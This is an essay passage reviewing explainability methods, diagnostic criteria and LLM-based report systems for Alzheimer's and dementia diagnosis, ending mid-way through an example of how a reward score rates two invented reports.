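Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because even twenty features have more than a million possible combinations. Software often estimates the values from a random sample of these combinations, so the results can change slightly from run to run. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) reports running one such version of SHAP twice on the same model and skin image. The two maps had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Changes in the data can have a larger effect. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* notes that SHAP values can vary substantially when researchers resample the patients, and recommends reporting a confidence interval with each value.

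Correlated features are a harder problem. The left and right hippocampus usually have similar volumes, so a model that uses only the left and one that uses only the right would make nearly the same predictions for most patients. SHAP would give all the credit to the left side in the first model and to the right side in the second. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* reports this problem with overlapping body measurements, such as waist circumference and body mass index, in data on 1,961 people. Many models predicted equally well but divided the credit differently. The study explained the most constrained model that still performed close to the best, which made the attributions steadier. A clinician who sees a small SHAP value for hippocampal volume still can't tell whether the feature was unimportant to the prediction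 or the credit went to something correlated with it.

In Alzheimer's models, the top-ranked feature seems to be more stable than the rest. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the MMSE score ranked first in both ADNI and OASIS-3, and that SHAP and a second attribution method agreed closely within each cohort. The order of the less important features changed between cohorts. A neurologist learns little from being told that the MMSE mattered most, and might have learned more from the lower-ranked features if their order had been stable.

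### Similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows earlier patients who resemble the current one. The software describes each patient with a list of numbers and finds the patients whose lists are closest. Suppose it uses w-scores for the hippocampus and the temporal lobe, and the current patient has −2.3 and −1.0. A past patient with −2.0 and −1.4 differs by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A second past patient, with −0.8 and 1.0, is 2.5 away, so the software would show the first.

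The clinician learns which past patients are most similar on these measurements, and perhaps what happened to them. The matches depend on which measurements are chosen. If they include only brain volumes, the closest matches for the 76-year-old woman may be people who never had a hallucination. The matched patients' recorded diagnoses may also be wrong.

Some systems instead show prototypes, typical cases that the model learned in training. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a breast ultrasound study in which radiologists saw matched prototypes, each prototype's contribution to the result and the model's probability of cancer. Junior radiologists' sensitivity rose by 11.3% at one of the cut-offs for suspicion. However, the study compared this with reading without AI, not with seeing the probability alone.

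### Testing whether an explanation is accurate

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several methods for making these maps by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones. A map that explains what the model learned should then change a great deal, but some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. The paper compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the shapes in a picture without any training.

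Grad-CAM passed a similar test on chest X-ray models in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). Neither result shows how a method will perform in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the outcome depends on the combination of method, model and task. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map could still highlight the wrong place.

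To test that, researchers need to know where the right place is. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 brain MRIs from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to train networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. A network could ordinarily estimate that volume from the size of the nearby ventricle, because the two are correlated, so the researchers first removed the part of each measurement that could be predicted from other brain regions. When they blanked out the hippocampus, the share of variation that a network could predict fell from 72% to 4%, which confirmed that almost all the usable information was there.

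Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last convolutional layer, ranked the hippocampus among the three most important regions in 6% of cases. SmoothGrad, a simpler method that adds random noise to the scan many times and averages the model's sensitivity to each point, did so in 99%. Siegel and colleagues also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. On the hippocampus task, LRP highlighted unrelated regions in 41% to 72% of cases, depending on the version.

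The ranking reversed on everyday photographs, where Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and LRP suit objects with sharp edges better than the gradual differences in a brain scan. They tested a limited range of networks, and predicting the volume of one region is simpler than diagnosing dementia. But a method that can't highlight the hippocampus when it holds nearly all the information is unlikely to be reliable when the evidence is spread across the brain.

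Explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same model. When Siegel and colleagues examined a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, LRP indicated that the ventricles contributed more to its estimates for people with multiple sclerosis than for healthy people, while SmoothGrad indicated that they contributed less. A clinician who saw only one of these maps would not know that the other contradicted it.

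These results weaken some earlier evidence from dementia research. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* used LRP and found that its maps matched the known anatomy of the disease. But LRP tends to highlight high-contrast borders such as the edges of the ventricles. Ventricles enlarge in dementia, so a map could match the known anatomy whatever features the model had used. Martin, Zhao and colleagues are more favourable to the maps in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, where they compare maps across methods and models to see where they converge. They report that the maps may contain information that helps predict later dementia, which is a good reason to use them in research but a weaker reason to show a clinician a single map.

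Even an accurate map can mislead a clinician. If a model judges hippocampal loss from the size of the ventricle, an accurate map will highlight the ventricle, and the clinician may take this as evidence of a different problem.

### What explanations add for clinicians

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Of the other 11 performance studies, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

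Only some of the performance studies compared the explained prediction with the label alone, while others compared it with no AI at all. Ud Din and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind, so we can't tell from the 23 positive results how often the explanations themselves helped.

Ud Din and colleagues describe three studies that had a label-only arm, and the explanation did not clearly improve accuracy in any of them. In a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came in sequence, it may partly reflect another look at the same scans. Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although most of it came from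 the label.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than in the simplest AI condition. In the third study, 16 orthopaedists did no better when colour-coded heat maps accompanied the AI's predictions. These are the three studies that address the question, and they are too few to show that explanations never help.

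Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in example-based explanations. In the strongest study of them they reviewed, 118 participants preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the prediction, over two kinds of heat map. But the participants weren't medical experts, and the study compared explanations only with each other. The wider evidence is also limited. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, such as whether explanations led clinicians to accept wrong predictions.

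### Six clinicians and four kinds of dementia explanation

Singh and colleagues trained a network on MRI scans to distinguish normal cognition, Alzheimer's disease (including MCI with memory loss) and frontotemporal dementia, then asked clinicians to compare several explanations of the model. The explanations were LRP heat maps, a short text, the test scores over time of the ten most similar past patients, and a summary of how similar groups of patients had fared.

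Fixed rules generated the text. For each brain region, the software calculated w-scores for volume, cortical thickness and importance in the LRP map. It named a region only if every applicable score was more than 2 standard deviations from normal in the direction of disease. It then graded the region by its average deviation, as mild between 2 and 3, moderate between 3 and 4, and strong above 4. A region with deviations of 2.4, 2.9 and 4.0 would average 3.1 and count as moderate. One with 2.4, 1.8 and 6.0 would average 3.4 but be left out, because one score is below 2. If many neighbouring regions qualified, the text named only the larger area that contained them, such as the left temporal lobe.

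Four radiologists and two neurologists discussed the explanations in interviews lasting about an hour or more. The radiologists preferred the text, which resembled the reports they already write, and found the heat maps of limited use. The neurologists valued the group summaries for discussions with colleagues. They thought similar past cases might help them encourage patients to live more healthily, but worried that seeing other people's decline would frighten some.

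These are opinions from six people, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select the neurologists at random. No one made diagnoses both with and without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the text improved accuracy. The text also depends partly on LRP. The volume and thickness rules should keep most normal regions out of the text, but a shrunken region could be missing because LRP gave it too little importance. A radiologist who took the text for a complete list of abnormalities would overlook that region.

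The radiologists also asked for explanations that follow diagnostic guidelines, such as those of the German Society for Neurology. The text lists and grades abnormal regions but doesn't relate them to any diagnostic criterion. "Moderate" damage to the left temporal lobe could fit either Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, so a clinician would still have to work out which.

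## What a structured, guideline-aligned report contains

A guideline-aligned report links each finding to a diagnostic criterion, which the text that Singh and colleagues generated did not do. The reports from Hou and colleagues' AD-CARE system are a useful model because neurologists and radiologists helped design them. Each report gives a diagnosis with a confidence level, the evidence for and against that diagnosis, notes on how the system resolved conflicting evidence, a comparison with diagnostic criteria, and recommendations.

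Some systems produce much shorter reports. *AD-Reasoning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses three fields: the reasoning, the diagnosis, and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. *EMAD* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three fields but links each sentence to the data entry that supports it and, where possible, to a region of the MRI.

### One patient's report, field by field

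Suppose a system receives the clinic's records for the 76-year-old woman described earlier, including her husband's account. The invented report below uses AD-CARE's fields but isn't limited to its three labels. Hou and colleagues have not tested AD-CARE on dementias other than Alzheimer's.

The report starts with the data. The system has a history from the patient and her husband, her MMSE and CDR scores, an MRI scan and an amyloid blood test. It has no medication list, no examination of her movement, no account of her sleep and no tau scan.

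AD-CARE works with whatever data it receives and doesn't estimate what's missing, but Hou and colleagues don't list missing data among the contents of the finished report. The report should have a separate field for it. Without one, "no hallucinations recorded" could mean that the husband denied any, that nobody asked him, or that his letter never reached the system, and only a denial would be evidence against Lewy body disease.

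The report then lists the findings, each with its source. Her husband reports two years of worsening memory, visual hallucinations and fluctuating alertness. She scored 22 out of 30 on the MMSE, losing points on word recall and copying a drawing, and her CDR is 1. Her hippocampal volume is 2.6 millilitres, 2.3 standard deviations below expected. The MRI shows no strokes, and the blood test is abnormal.

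AD-CARE can also attach a picture of how a patient's brain might look 6 to 18 months later, which one of its tools generates from the current scan. Because this picture is a forecast rather than a finding, a report should place it well apart from the real scan.

The report then compares the findings with a named set of rules. McKhann, Knopman and colleagues (2011), in *The diagnosis of dementia due to Alzheimer’s disease*, set out the NIA-AA criteria for the dementia stage. In abridged form, the comparison looks like this:

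| NIA-AA 2011 criterion | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms interfere with usual activities | Met | Husband has taken over the bills and cooking |
| Decline from an earlier level | Met | Husband's account |
| Delirium or psychiatric illness does not explain the symptoms | Not established | Alertness fluctuates; no medication list |
| At least two areas of thinking or behaviour impaired | Met | Word recall and copying |
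| Gradual onset and clear worsening | Met | Two years, no sudden start |
| Memory or another typical area affected first and most | Met | Memory |
| No substantial disease of the brain's blood vessels | Met | No strokes on MRI |
| No core features of dementia with Lewy bodies | Not met | Visual hallucinations, fluctuating alertness |

She doesn't meet the Lewy body criterion, which rules out "probable Alzheimer's dementia" however well she meets the others. But the 2011 criteria have a weaker category, "possible Alzheimer's dementia", which covers people who have signs of a second disease. She fits this category if her doctors can exclude delirium.

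A report that used only Alzheimer's criteria would stop here. Under the 2017 consensus criteria for dementia with Lewy bodies, two core features are enough for a "probable" diagnosis, and she has two. A good report would therefore assess her findings against both sets of criteria.

The patient's memory loss, small hippocampus and abnormal blood test support Alzheimer's disease. Her hallucinations and fluctuating alertness count against Alzheimer's as the only cause. Listing the evidence for and against in two columns makes it easy to read, but can also make weak evidence look as good as strong evidence. Here, the small hippocampus is weaker evidence than the blood test, because several diseases can shrink the hippocampus, whereas the blood test detects Alzheimer's pathology.

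*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes an 89-year-old man who had been diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's disease several years earlier. His hippocampus had shrunk markedly on both sides and his amyloid scan was abnormal, but a tau scan showed too little tau to explain the shrinkage or his symptoms. The paper concludes that he probably also had LATE, a disease in which another protein, TDP-43, damages the same part of the brain. A report that listed the shrinkage simply as support for Alzheimer's disease would have reinforced an incomplete diagnosis.

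The report on the 76-year-old woman should give a separate confidence level for each part of its conclusion. It can give high confidence that she has mild dementia, provided that delirium isn't the explanation, and fairly high confidence that Alzheimer's pathology is present. It should give low confidence that Alzheimer's disease is the main cause of her symptoms. "Alzheimer's disease, medium confidence" would hide these differences. It would also be hard to act on, because a clinician can't compare "medium" with a treatment threshold of 0.75 unless the developers report how often medium-confidence diagnoses are correct.

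The report ends by recommending that her doctors review her medication, rule out delirium, examine her for stiffness and slowness, and ask whether she acts out her dreams. If doubt remains, a tau scan could help. Jack and colleagues discuss a very similar patient, who has hallucinations, the movement problems typical of Parkinson's disease and a positive Alzheimer's biomarker. In such a patient, an abnormal tau scan would suggest that Alzheimer's disease is a dominant contributor to the symptoms, and a normal one that it may be less important. A spinal fluid test can also look for alpha-synuclein, the protein in Lewy bodies. The report should state what each result would change, because "consider further testing" would give the neurologist no more information than the probability of 0.86 did.

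### How a measurement becomes a finding

AD-CARE's hippocampus tool typically returns volumes in millilitres, which are hard to interpret without comparing them with those of similar people. Chen and colleagues show one way to do this in AD-MultiSense, a dataset of 10,378 visits by 2,619 people in ADNI and an Australian cohort. Their software converts each measurement into a z-score, which works like the w-score described earlier, and then into a standard phrase.

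In one of their examples, an 88-year-old woman has a hippocampal volume of 4,724 mm³, which is 27.3% below the reference average, and a z-score of −2.19. These figures imply an average of about 6,498 mm³ and a standard deviation of about 810 mm³:

z = (4,724 − 6,498) / 810 = −2.19

About 1.4% of the reference population would have a smaller hippocampus. The software then picks a word for the atrophy, or shrinkage:

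| Distance below average, in standard deviations | Word in the report |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | Mild |
| 1.5 to 2 | Moderate |
| 2 to 3 | Significant |
| More than 3 | Profound |

So a volume of 4,724 mm³ becomes "significant atrophy". The word "significant" is a convention that varies between developers. In the text that Singh and colleagues generated, a region with an average deviation between 2 and 3 was only "mild". "Significant" could also suggest statistical significance or clinical importance, neither of which the z-score establishes. About 16% of a healthy reference population falls more than one standard deviation below average and would be labelled as having at least "mild atrophy".

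Hard cut-offs can also give nearly identical measurements different labels. A patient with a z-score of −1.99 has a hippocampus of about 4,886 mm³, and a patient at −2.01 has one of about 4,870 mm³. The difference is only 16 mm³, or 0.3%, but the first patient's atrophy is labelled "moderate" and the second's "significant". The patient at −1.99 gets the same label as a patient at −1.51, whose hippocampus is about 390 mm³ larger. If a second scan of the same brain could easily differ by 2%, or nearly 100 mm³, the label for the patient at −1.99 would depend on chance.

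This matters little if the clinician also sees the number, but much more if a later step uses only the word. If a system counts "significant" atrophy as evidence of neurodegeneration but ignores "moderate" atrophy, the patient at −1.99 would lose a supporting finding, and perhaps a diagnosis, because of a 16 mm³ difference.

Chen and colleagues apply an even stricter cut-off to laboratory results, which they leave out of the report unless they are more than 2 standard deviations from average. A vitamin B12 level 1.99 standard deviations below average would not appear. A clinician who assumed that omitted results were normal might then miss a possible B12 deficiency, which can impair memory and is treatable.

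A report can avoid most of this by printing the value, the z-score and the comparison group next to the word. It can also include a borderline category. For Alzheimer's biomarkers, Jack and colleagues suggest two cut-offs, with values between them labeled indeterminate and a wider gap for less precise tests. If a report called every hippocampal z-score between −1.8 and −2.2 borderline, patients at −1.99 and −2.01 would get the same word. Crossing −2.2 would still change the word, but from "borderline" to "abnormal" rather than from "normal" to "abnormal".

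### Four definitions of Alzheimer's disease

Even when the findings are settled, the diagnosis depends on which criteria the report applies. The 2011 NIA-AA criteria for diagnosing patients start from symptoms. McKhann and colleagues wanted general clinicians to be able to use the dementia criteria without advanced imaging, spinal fluid tests or neuropsychological testing, so biomarkers can support the diagnosis but aren't necessary for it.

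Separate 2011 recommendations cover MCI due to Alzheimer's disease. According to *Evaluating p-tau217 and p-tau231 as Biomarkers for Early Diagnosis and Differentiation*, a person who meets the usual definition of MCI qualifies for this diagnosis if someone has noticed a change in their thinking and Alzheimer's disease is the likely cause. A third set describes a "preclinical" phase that only biomarkers can reveal. This category is for research, not clinical diagnosis.

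The 2018 NIA-AA research framework removed symptoms from the definition of Alzheimer's disease. It sorted biomarkers into three groups: A for amyloid, T for tau and N for neurodegeneration, which includes brain shrinkage on an MRI scan. According to *Using cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers to diagnose Alzheimer's disease*, any abnormal amyloid result placed a person on the "Alzheimer's continuum", regardless of the other two groups. The label "Alzheimer's disease" also required abnormal tau.

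The 2024 revision by Jack and colleagues also defines the disease by biomarkers, but it requires only one abnormal result from a group of tests called Core 1. The Core 1 tests accurate enough for diagnosis are amyloid PET, certain protein ratios in spinal fluid, and blood tests that are at least 90% accurate in the people who will take them.

Jack and colleagues use autopsy data to justify dropping the tau requirement, even though Alzheimer's disease consists of both plaques and tangles. Amyloid PET reliably detects only moderate or frequent plaques, and among 4,637 people with symptoms whose brains had that many, 95% also had enough tangles for a pathologist to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Among people without symptoms, the figure was 74% in one group and 87% in another. Dropping the requirement is therefore well supported for patients who come to a clinic with memory problems, but less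 so for people without symptoms.

The 2024 criteria cover severity separately, with a biological stage from A to D based on tau PET and a clinical stage from 0 to 6 based on symptoms. The 76-year-old woman, who can no longer manage bills or cooking, would be at clinical stage 4 if she can still wash and dress herself.

The International Working Group (IWG), a rival panel of dementia specialists, requires symptoms as well as a positive biomarker to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) specify that the symptoms must fit a recognized clinical pattern, such as a particular kind of memory loss. They acknowledge that their approach and the 2024 revision have similar implications for people who are already impaired.

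The older criteria can still give a different answer for such people. Under the 2011 criteria, the 76-year-old woman has *possible* Alzheimer's dementia because of her hallucinations. Under the 2024 criteria, a sufficiently accurate blood test establishes that she has Alzheimer's disease, and her neurologist must then judge how much of her impairment it explains. Someone who saw only the two conclusions might think the evidence had changed.

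### A healthy person with an abnormal amyloid scan

The sharpest disagreement is over people without symptoms. For example, a hypothetical 65-year-old man in a research study has normal memory and thinking but an abnormal amyloid PET scan. He has not had a tau scan.

| Criteria | His classification |
|---|---|
| NIA-AA 2011 | Neither MCI nor dementia; "preclinical Alzheimer's disease" for research purposes only |
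| NIA-AA 2018 | On the Alzheimer's continuum; Alzheimer's disease only if tau is also abnormal |
| Alzheimer's Association 2024 | Alzheimer's disease, clinical stage 1 |
| IWG 2024 | At risk of Alzheimer's disease, but does not have it |

Jack and colleagues compare his situation to that of someone with a slow-growing cancer found by a test before it causes symptoms. Many people with amyloid never develop symptoms, but Jack and colleagues attribute this to death from other causes, which they think shouldn't determine what counts as a disease. They also point to Down syndrome, in which nearly everyone has Alzheimer's pathology by their mid-40s and one study put the lifetime risk of dementia at 95%.

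Dubois and colleagues accept the cancer analogy for Down syndrome and rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's disease, but not for the ordinary form. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with a positive amyloid test has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk for a man with a negative test. That implies a risk of about 13% with a negative test, a difference of about 9 percentage points. They see no benefit, and possible psychological and social harm, in telling a man who tests positive that he has a disease whose symptoms he will probably never develop.

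If a tau scan showed tau in this man's outer cortex, the IWG would also include "Alzheimer's disease" in his diagnosis, as "presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease". Jack and colleagues cite a large analysis of healthy people in which those with abnormal amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate of those whose amyloid and tau scans were both normal. The rate was 5.6 times as high with tau confined to the inner temporal lobe, and about 40 times as high with tau in the outer cortex.

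Much of this dispute is about what "disease" should mean. In *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, Sperling (2026) defends the Alzheimer's Association's definition but agrees that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never become impaired. In *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD*, Villain (2025) defends the IWG's definition and puts the risk of progression with amyloid alone at 5% to 31%. Both sides advise against testing healthy people outside research.

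The disagreement was still open in mid-2026, when Terman (2026) compared the two frameworks as competitors in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*. The opinion article *From clinical judgment to biology* favors the IWG's position as the more prudent one for clinics. That seems right for this man, because a one-in-five lifetime risk is poor grounds for telling someone he has the disease. But it doesn't settle which definition is better for developing drugs, since Sperling argues that treatment may work best before symptoms appear.

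The choice of criteria also affects how researchers score a system. Hou and colleagues used the diagnoses each cohort's clinicians had given, so this man would probably count as normal. A system that applied the 2024 criteria correctly would diagnose him with Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers would mark it wrong.

### Why a report has to name its criteria and their version

The name "NIA-AA" alone doesn't identify a single set of criteria. Chen and colleagues describe their system's diagnoses as consistent with NIA-AA criteria, but they give no year and cite both the 2011 and 2018 documents, only one of which requires symptoms for a diagnosis. Hou and colleagues cite both the 2011 NIA-AA criteria and the IWG's 2021 criteria.

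Even the name of the 2024 revision varies. The Alzheimer's Association convened the workgroup behind it, but *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2026 article, credits the revision to both the National Institute on Aging (NIA) and the Alzheimer's Association (AA). Someone who reads "meets NIA-AA criteria" in a report could reasonably think of any of three documents.

Developers also need to take the rules from the original text. *Machine Learning and Multimodal Biomarker Discovery in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review, gives the proteins NfL and GFAP as examples of Core 2 biomarkers, which help to stage Alzheimer's disease. Jack and colleagues classify both as non-specific because they also rise in other brain diseases. A system built from the review's summary could mistake general damage to nerve cells for advancing Alzheimer's disease, and its report would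 still cite the 2024 criteria.

A usable criteria field would therefore give the organization, the year and the exact rule, as in "Alzheimer's Association 2024: one abnormal Core 1 biomarker". Where the current criteria classify a patient differently, as they do the 65-year-old man, the report should give both classifications. It should also store the findings separately from the conclusion, so that a clinic can apply new criteria to old cases without repeating tests.

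### Criteria can be wrong

One could object that this gives too much authority to guidelines that committees keep revising. *Circulating Biomarkers for the Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease* traces the revisions back to the 1984 criteria, which required no biomarkers. A person with abnormal amyloid and normal tau did not meet the 2018 definition of Alzheimer's disease but meets the 2024 definition, even if nothing in their brain has changed. Dubois and colleagues accepted blood tests for diagnosis only if they were approved, and the FDA has since begun to clear such tests.

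Some of the boundaries are also matters of choice. *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?* describes how the IWG, in an earlier version of its position from 2016, separated "disease" from "at risk" by the likelihood of progression and acknowledged that where to draw the line was a decision, not an objective fact. Interests may also play a part. Jack and colleagues sought a balance of academic and industry members for their workgroup, and companies that sell amyloid-removing drugs have a stake in a definition based on amyloid. Dubois and colleagues warn that such a definition could encourage regulators to accept amyloid removal as proof that a drug works. They point to gantenerumab, which cleared about as much amyloid as an approved drug but did not help patients.

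Criteria can also fit some patients worse than others. Dubois and colleagues note that biomarker cut-offs derived from White North Americans and Europeans have not generalized well to more diverse populations. A report that followed such a cut-off exactly would repeat its errors in every clinic that used the system.

These are good reasons not to treat "criteria met" as "diagnosis correct", but weaker reasons to leave the criteria out. A model that returns only a label also uses someone's definition of Alzheimer's disease, learned from the diagnoses in its training data, and that definition may be just as outdated. When a report names its rule, a neurologist who prefers the IWG's position can see that the 65-year-old man's diagnosis depends on one amyloid scan, and can reject the rule but keep the finding.

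The case of an 88-year-old woman in AD-MultiSense shows how such a dispute might go. The system by Chen and colleagues classified her as having MCI, with medium confidence. Its explanation was that raised total tau and P-tau in her spinal fluid "suggest Alzheimer's pathology despite normal amyloid PET". But the patient data printed with this answer include no P-tau result. Also, under the 2018 NIA-AA framework, a person with normal amyloid is not on the Alzheimer's continuum, and raised total tau is only a sign of neurodegeneration. Under the 2024 criteria, total tau counts towards diagnosis only as a ratio to amyloid.

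MCI may well be the right stage for her, since she scored 20 out of 30 on a cognitive test. The stated cause is much more doubtful. Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of their system combining evidence well, so a reader can't rely on the developers to notice such mistakes. A neurologist could find both mistakes by checking the reasoning against the data and the criteria, but not from "MCI, medium confidence" alone.

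## How systems generate guideline-aligned reports

Developers have mainly used two designs to produce guideline-aligned reports. Both rely on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. In the first, used by AD-CARE, an existing language model runs measuring tools and compares their results with the text of a guideline. In the second, used by AD-Reasoning and EMAD, developers train a model on example reports and then reward it for writing reports that follow the guideline.

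### An agent with measuring tools

AD-CARE is an agent, meaning a language model selects which other programs to run and then works with their results. Hou and colleagues used one language model to plan and another to write the report.

Suppose a clinic enters the records of the 76-year-old woman. The planner separates the text (her test scores, her blood result and her husband's account) from the MRI scan, lists the analyses her case needs and picks tools for them from a set of six. Four measure volumes on an MRI scan, one each for the whole brain, the hippocampus, the grey matter and the white matter. Another calculates a genetic risk score, and the last generates the forecast of her future brain scan. The planner skips the genetic tool because she has had no genetic test.

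For patients with genetic data, that tool computes a polygenic hazard score, which combines the effects of many gene variants. In scores of this type, each variant slightly raises or lowers a total, and the exponential of that total multiplies the average risk for the person's age. A total of 0.7 would double a yearly risk from 2% to 4%, because exp(0.7) is about 2. A high score only forecasts risk and, unlike an abnormal amyloid test, doesn't show that the disease is already present.

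After a tool runs, the second language model checks that it worked and that its result is plausible. If either check fails, the planner runs the tool again, up to a set limit. The plausibility check should catch a hippocampal volume of 26 millilitres, but it would probably miss a volume of 3.1 millilitres when the true figure was 2.6, because both are realistic.

The second model then receives the measurements, the patient's records, the guideline text and some example diagnoses, and writes the report. AD-CARE uses the same language model to resolve conflicts in the evidence and to check that the report complies with the guideline. If the model missed the rule that excludes Lewy body dementia when writing the report, it might well miss it again when checking.

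Another way to reduce such errors is to analyse each case several times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Large Language Models for Clinical Alzheimer’s Disease Assessment* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this on clinic notes from 698 patients. A language model writes four separate analyses of each patient, covering the six areas of the CDR scale. It then merges them into a single account and grades the patient from that, without counting how many of the four analyses supported each grade. The system also chooses between only two grades at a time. If the choice is between 0.5 and 1 and the model outputs 2, the software changes the grade to 1. A report could then describe moderate dementia but end with the grade for mild dementia.

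### How much the agent adds to a language model

AD-CARE gave the right label (normal, MCI or AD) in 84.9% of 10,303 cases from six cohorts. Its accuracy ranged from 80.4% in ADNI to 98.8% in OASIS, which is much easier because it has no MCI cases. In the two Chinese hospital cohorts, which are closer to ordinary practice, its accuracy was 87.4% and 85.7%.

Hou and colleagues counted repeat visits by the same person as separate cases, so the 10,303 cases come from fewer people, and the confidence interval of 84.2% to 85.6% is probably too narrow. They argue that repeat visits can't cause data leakage because they did no training. However, they had used images from ADNI and OASIS-3, two of their test sources, to train the tool that forecasts brain scans. This would matter if the forecasts influenced any diagnoses.

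They also ran eight language models on the ADNI cases, first alone and then as part of AD-CARE. The table shows four of them.

| Language model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy within AD-CARE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 68.6% | 78.7% | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 80.4% | 10.7 |
| Qwen-max | 73.1% | 79.9% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.2% | 79.5% | 2.3 |

The models that did better alone gained less, and all eight ended up between 78.7% and 80.4%. Hou and colleagues see this convergence as a strength, because a hospital could use a cheap model and lose little accuracy. In their comparison, the cheapest model cost $2.77 to run and the most expensive cost $70.32. But the convergence could also mean that about 80% is close to the best anyone can do with these data and labels, since the boundary between normal cognition and MCI depends partly on clinical judgement.

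All of these models are now old. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the four when used alone, is a small model from August 2025. If the pattern in the table continues, the best current models would gain little accuracy from AD-CARE, and the main reason to use it would be the report it produces.

The comparison also changed several things at once, because AD-CARE gives a model measuring tools, guideline text, example diagnoses and a planned series of steps. GPT-4o's gain of 10.7 points therefore doesn't show that following a guideline makes a diagnosis more accurate. The brain volumes might account for most of the gain.

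### Example reports for training

AD-Reasoning and EMAD use a much smaller language model, with about one billion parameters, and separate networks that convert the MRI scan and clinical records into a form the model can use. A model this small needs many example reports to learn from. Chen and colleagues needed one for each of the 10,378 visits in AD-MultiSense, so they had a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, write the reasoning.

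Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a patient's data as text, told it to act as an Alzheimer's specialist, and asked for its reasoning, a diagnosis and a confidence level. A second program compared this diagnosis with the one recorded by the cohort's clinicians. If they differed, DeepSeek-V3 tried again, up to twice, with prompts that linked clinical findings to NIA-AA rules. If its diagnosis still didn't match, the researchers gave it the clinicians' diagnosis and told it to revise its reasoning to fit.

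The comparison program checked only the diagnosis, so a report that gave the correct label, "MCI", because of a misread blood test would pass on the first attempt. In the hardest cases, DeepSeek-V3 was given the diagnosis and wrote a report to support it. Experts reviewed a random sample of the reports, but Chen and colleagues don't give the sample size or the number of errors found.

Chen and colleagues' published examples suggest that errors remained. Five of the six sample descriptions of brain measurements in the EMAD paper's supplement use a milder word than the supplement's own thresholds require. One describes a hippocampus with a z-score of −3.21 as having "significant atrophy", although anything below −3 should be "profound". In another example, the reference report gives a score of 24 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short thinking test, but EMAD's report and the data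 entry linked to it both give 20. If the data entry is right, the reference report, which Chen and colleagues label "ground truth", is wrong.

Their scores for report quality measure how closely a generated report resembles the reference report in wording or meaning, so a model can raise its score by writing more like DeepSeek-V3.

### Rewards for following the guideline

After learning to imitate the example reports, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several reports on the same patient, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring reports more likely. The score in AD-Reasoning is

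R = format + NIA-AA + consistency

Format is worth 1 if the report has all three fields and a valid confidence level. Consistency is worth 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the reasoning supports the diagnosis. The NIA-AA score is

NIA-AA = 0.4 × category + 0.3 × biomarkers + 0.3 × cognitive features

EMAD uses the same three parts, with an adjustable weight on each.

The category score is based on the presence of words that belong to the diagnosis and the absence of words that contradict it. The biomarker score covers amyloid (weight 0.4), P-tau (0.3) and total tau (0.3), with credit for mentioning each marker and calling it normal or abnormal. The last score covers memory (0.4), executive function such as planning (0.3), visuospatial skill (0.2) and language (0.1), with credit for mentioning each area and giving detail about it.

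Two invented reports on the 76-year-old woman show how this works. She lost points on word recall and copying a drawing, her amyloid blood test is abnormal, and nobody has measured her tau. Both reports have all three fields and give "Dementia" as the diagnosis.

- Report A states that word recall and copying are impaired, that her husband has taken over the bills, that amyloid is abnormal, and that there are no results for total tau or P-tau.
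- Report B states that word recall, planning, copying and naming are impaired, and that amyloid, total tau and P-tau are all abnormal.

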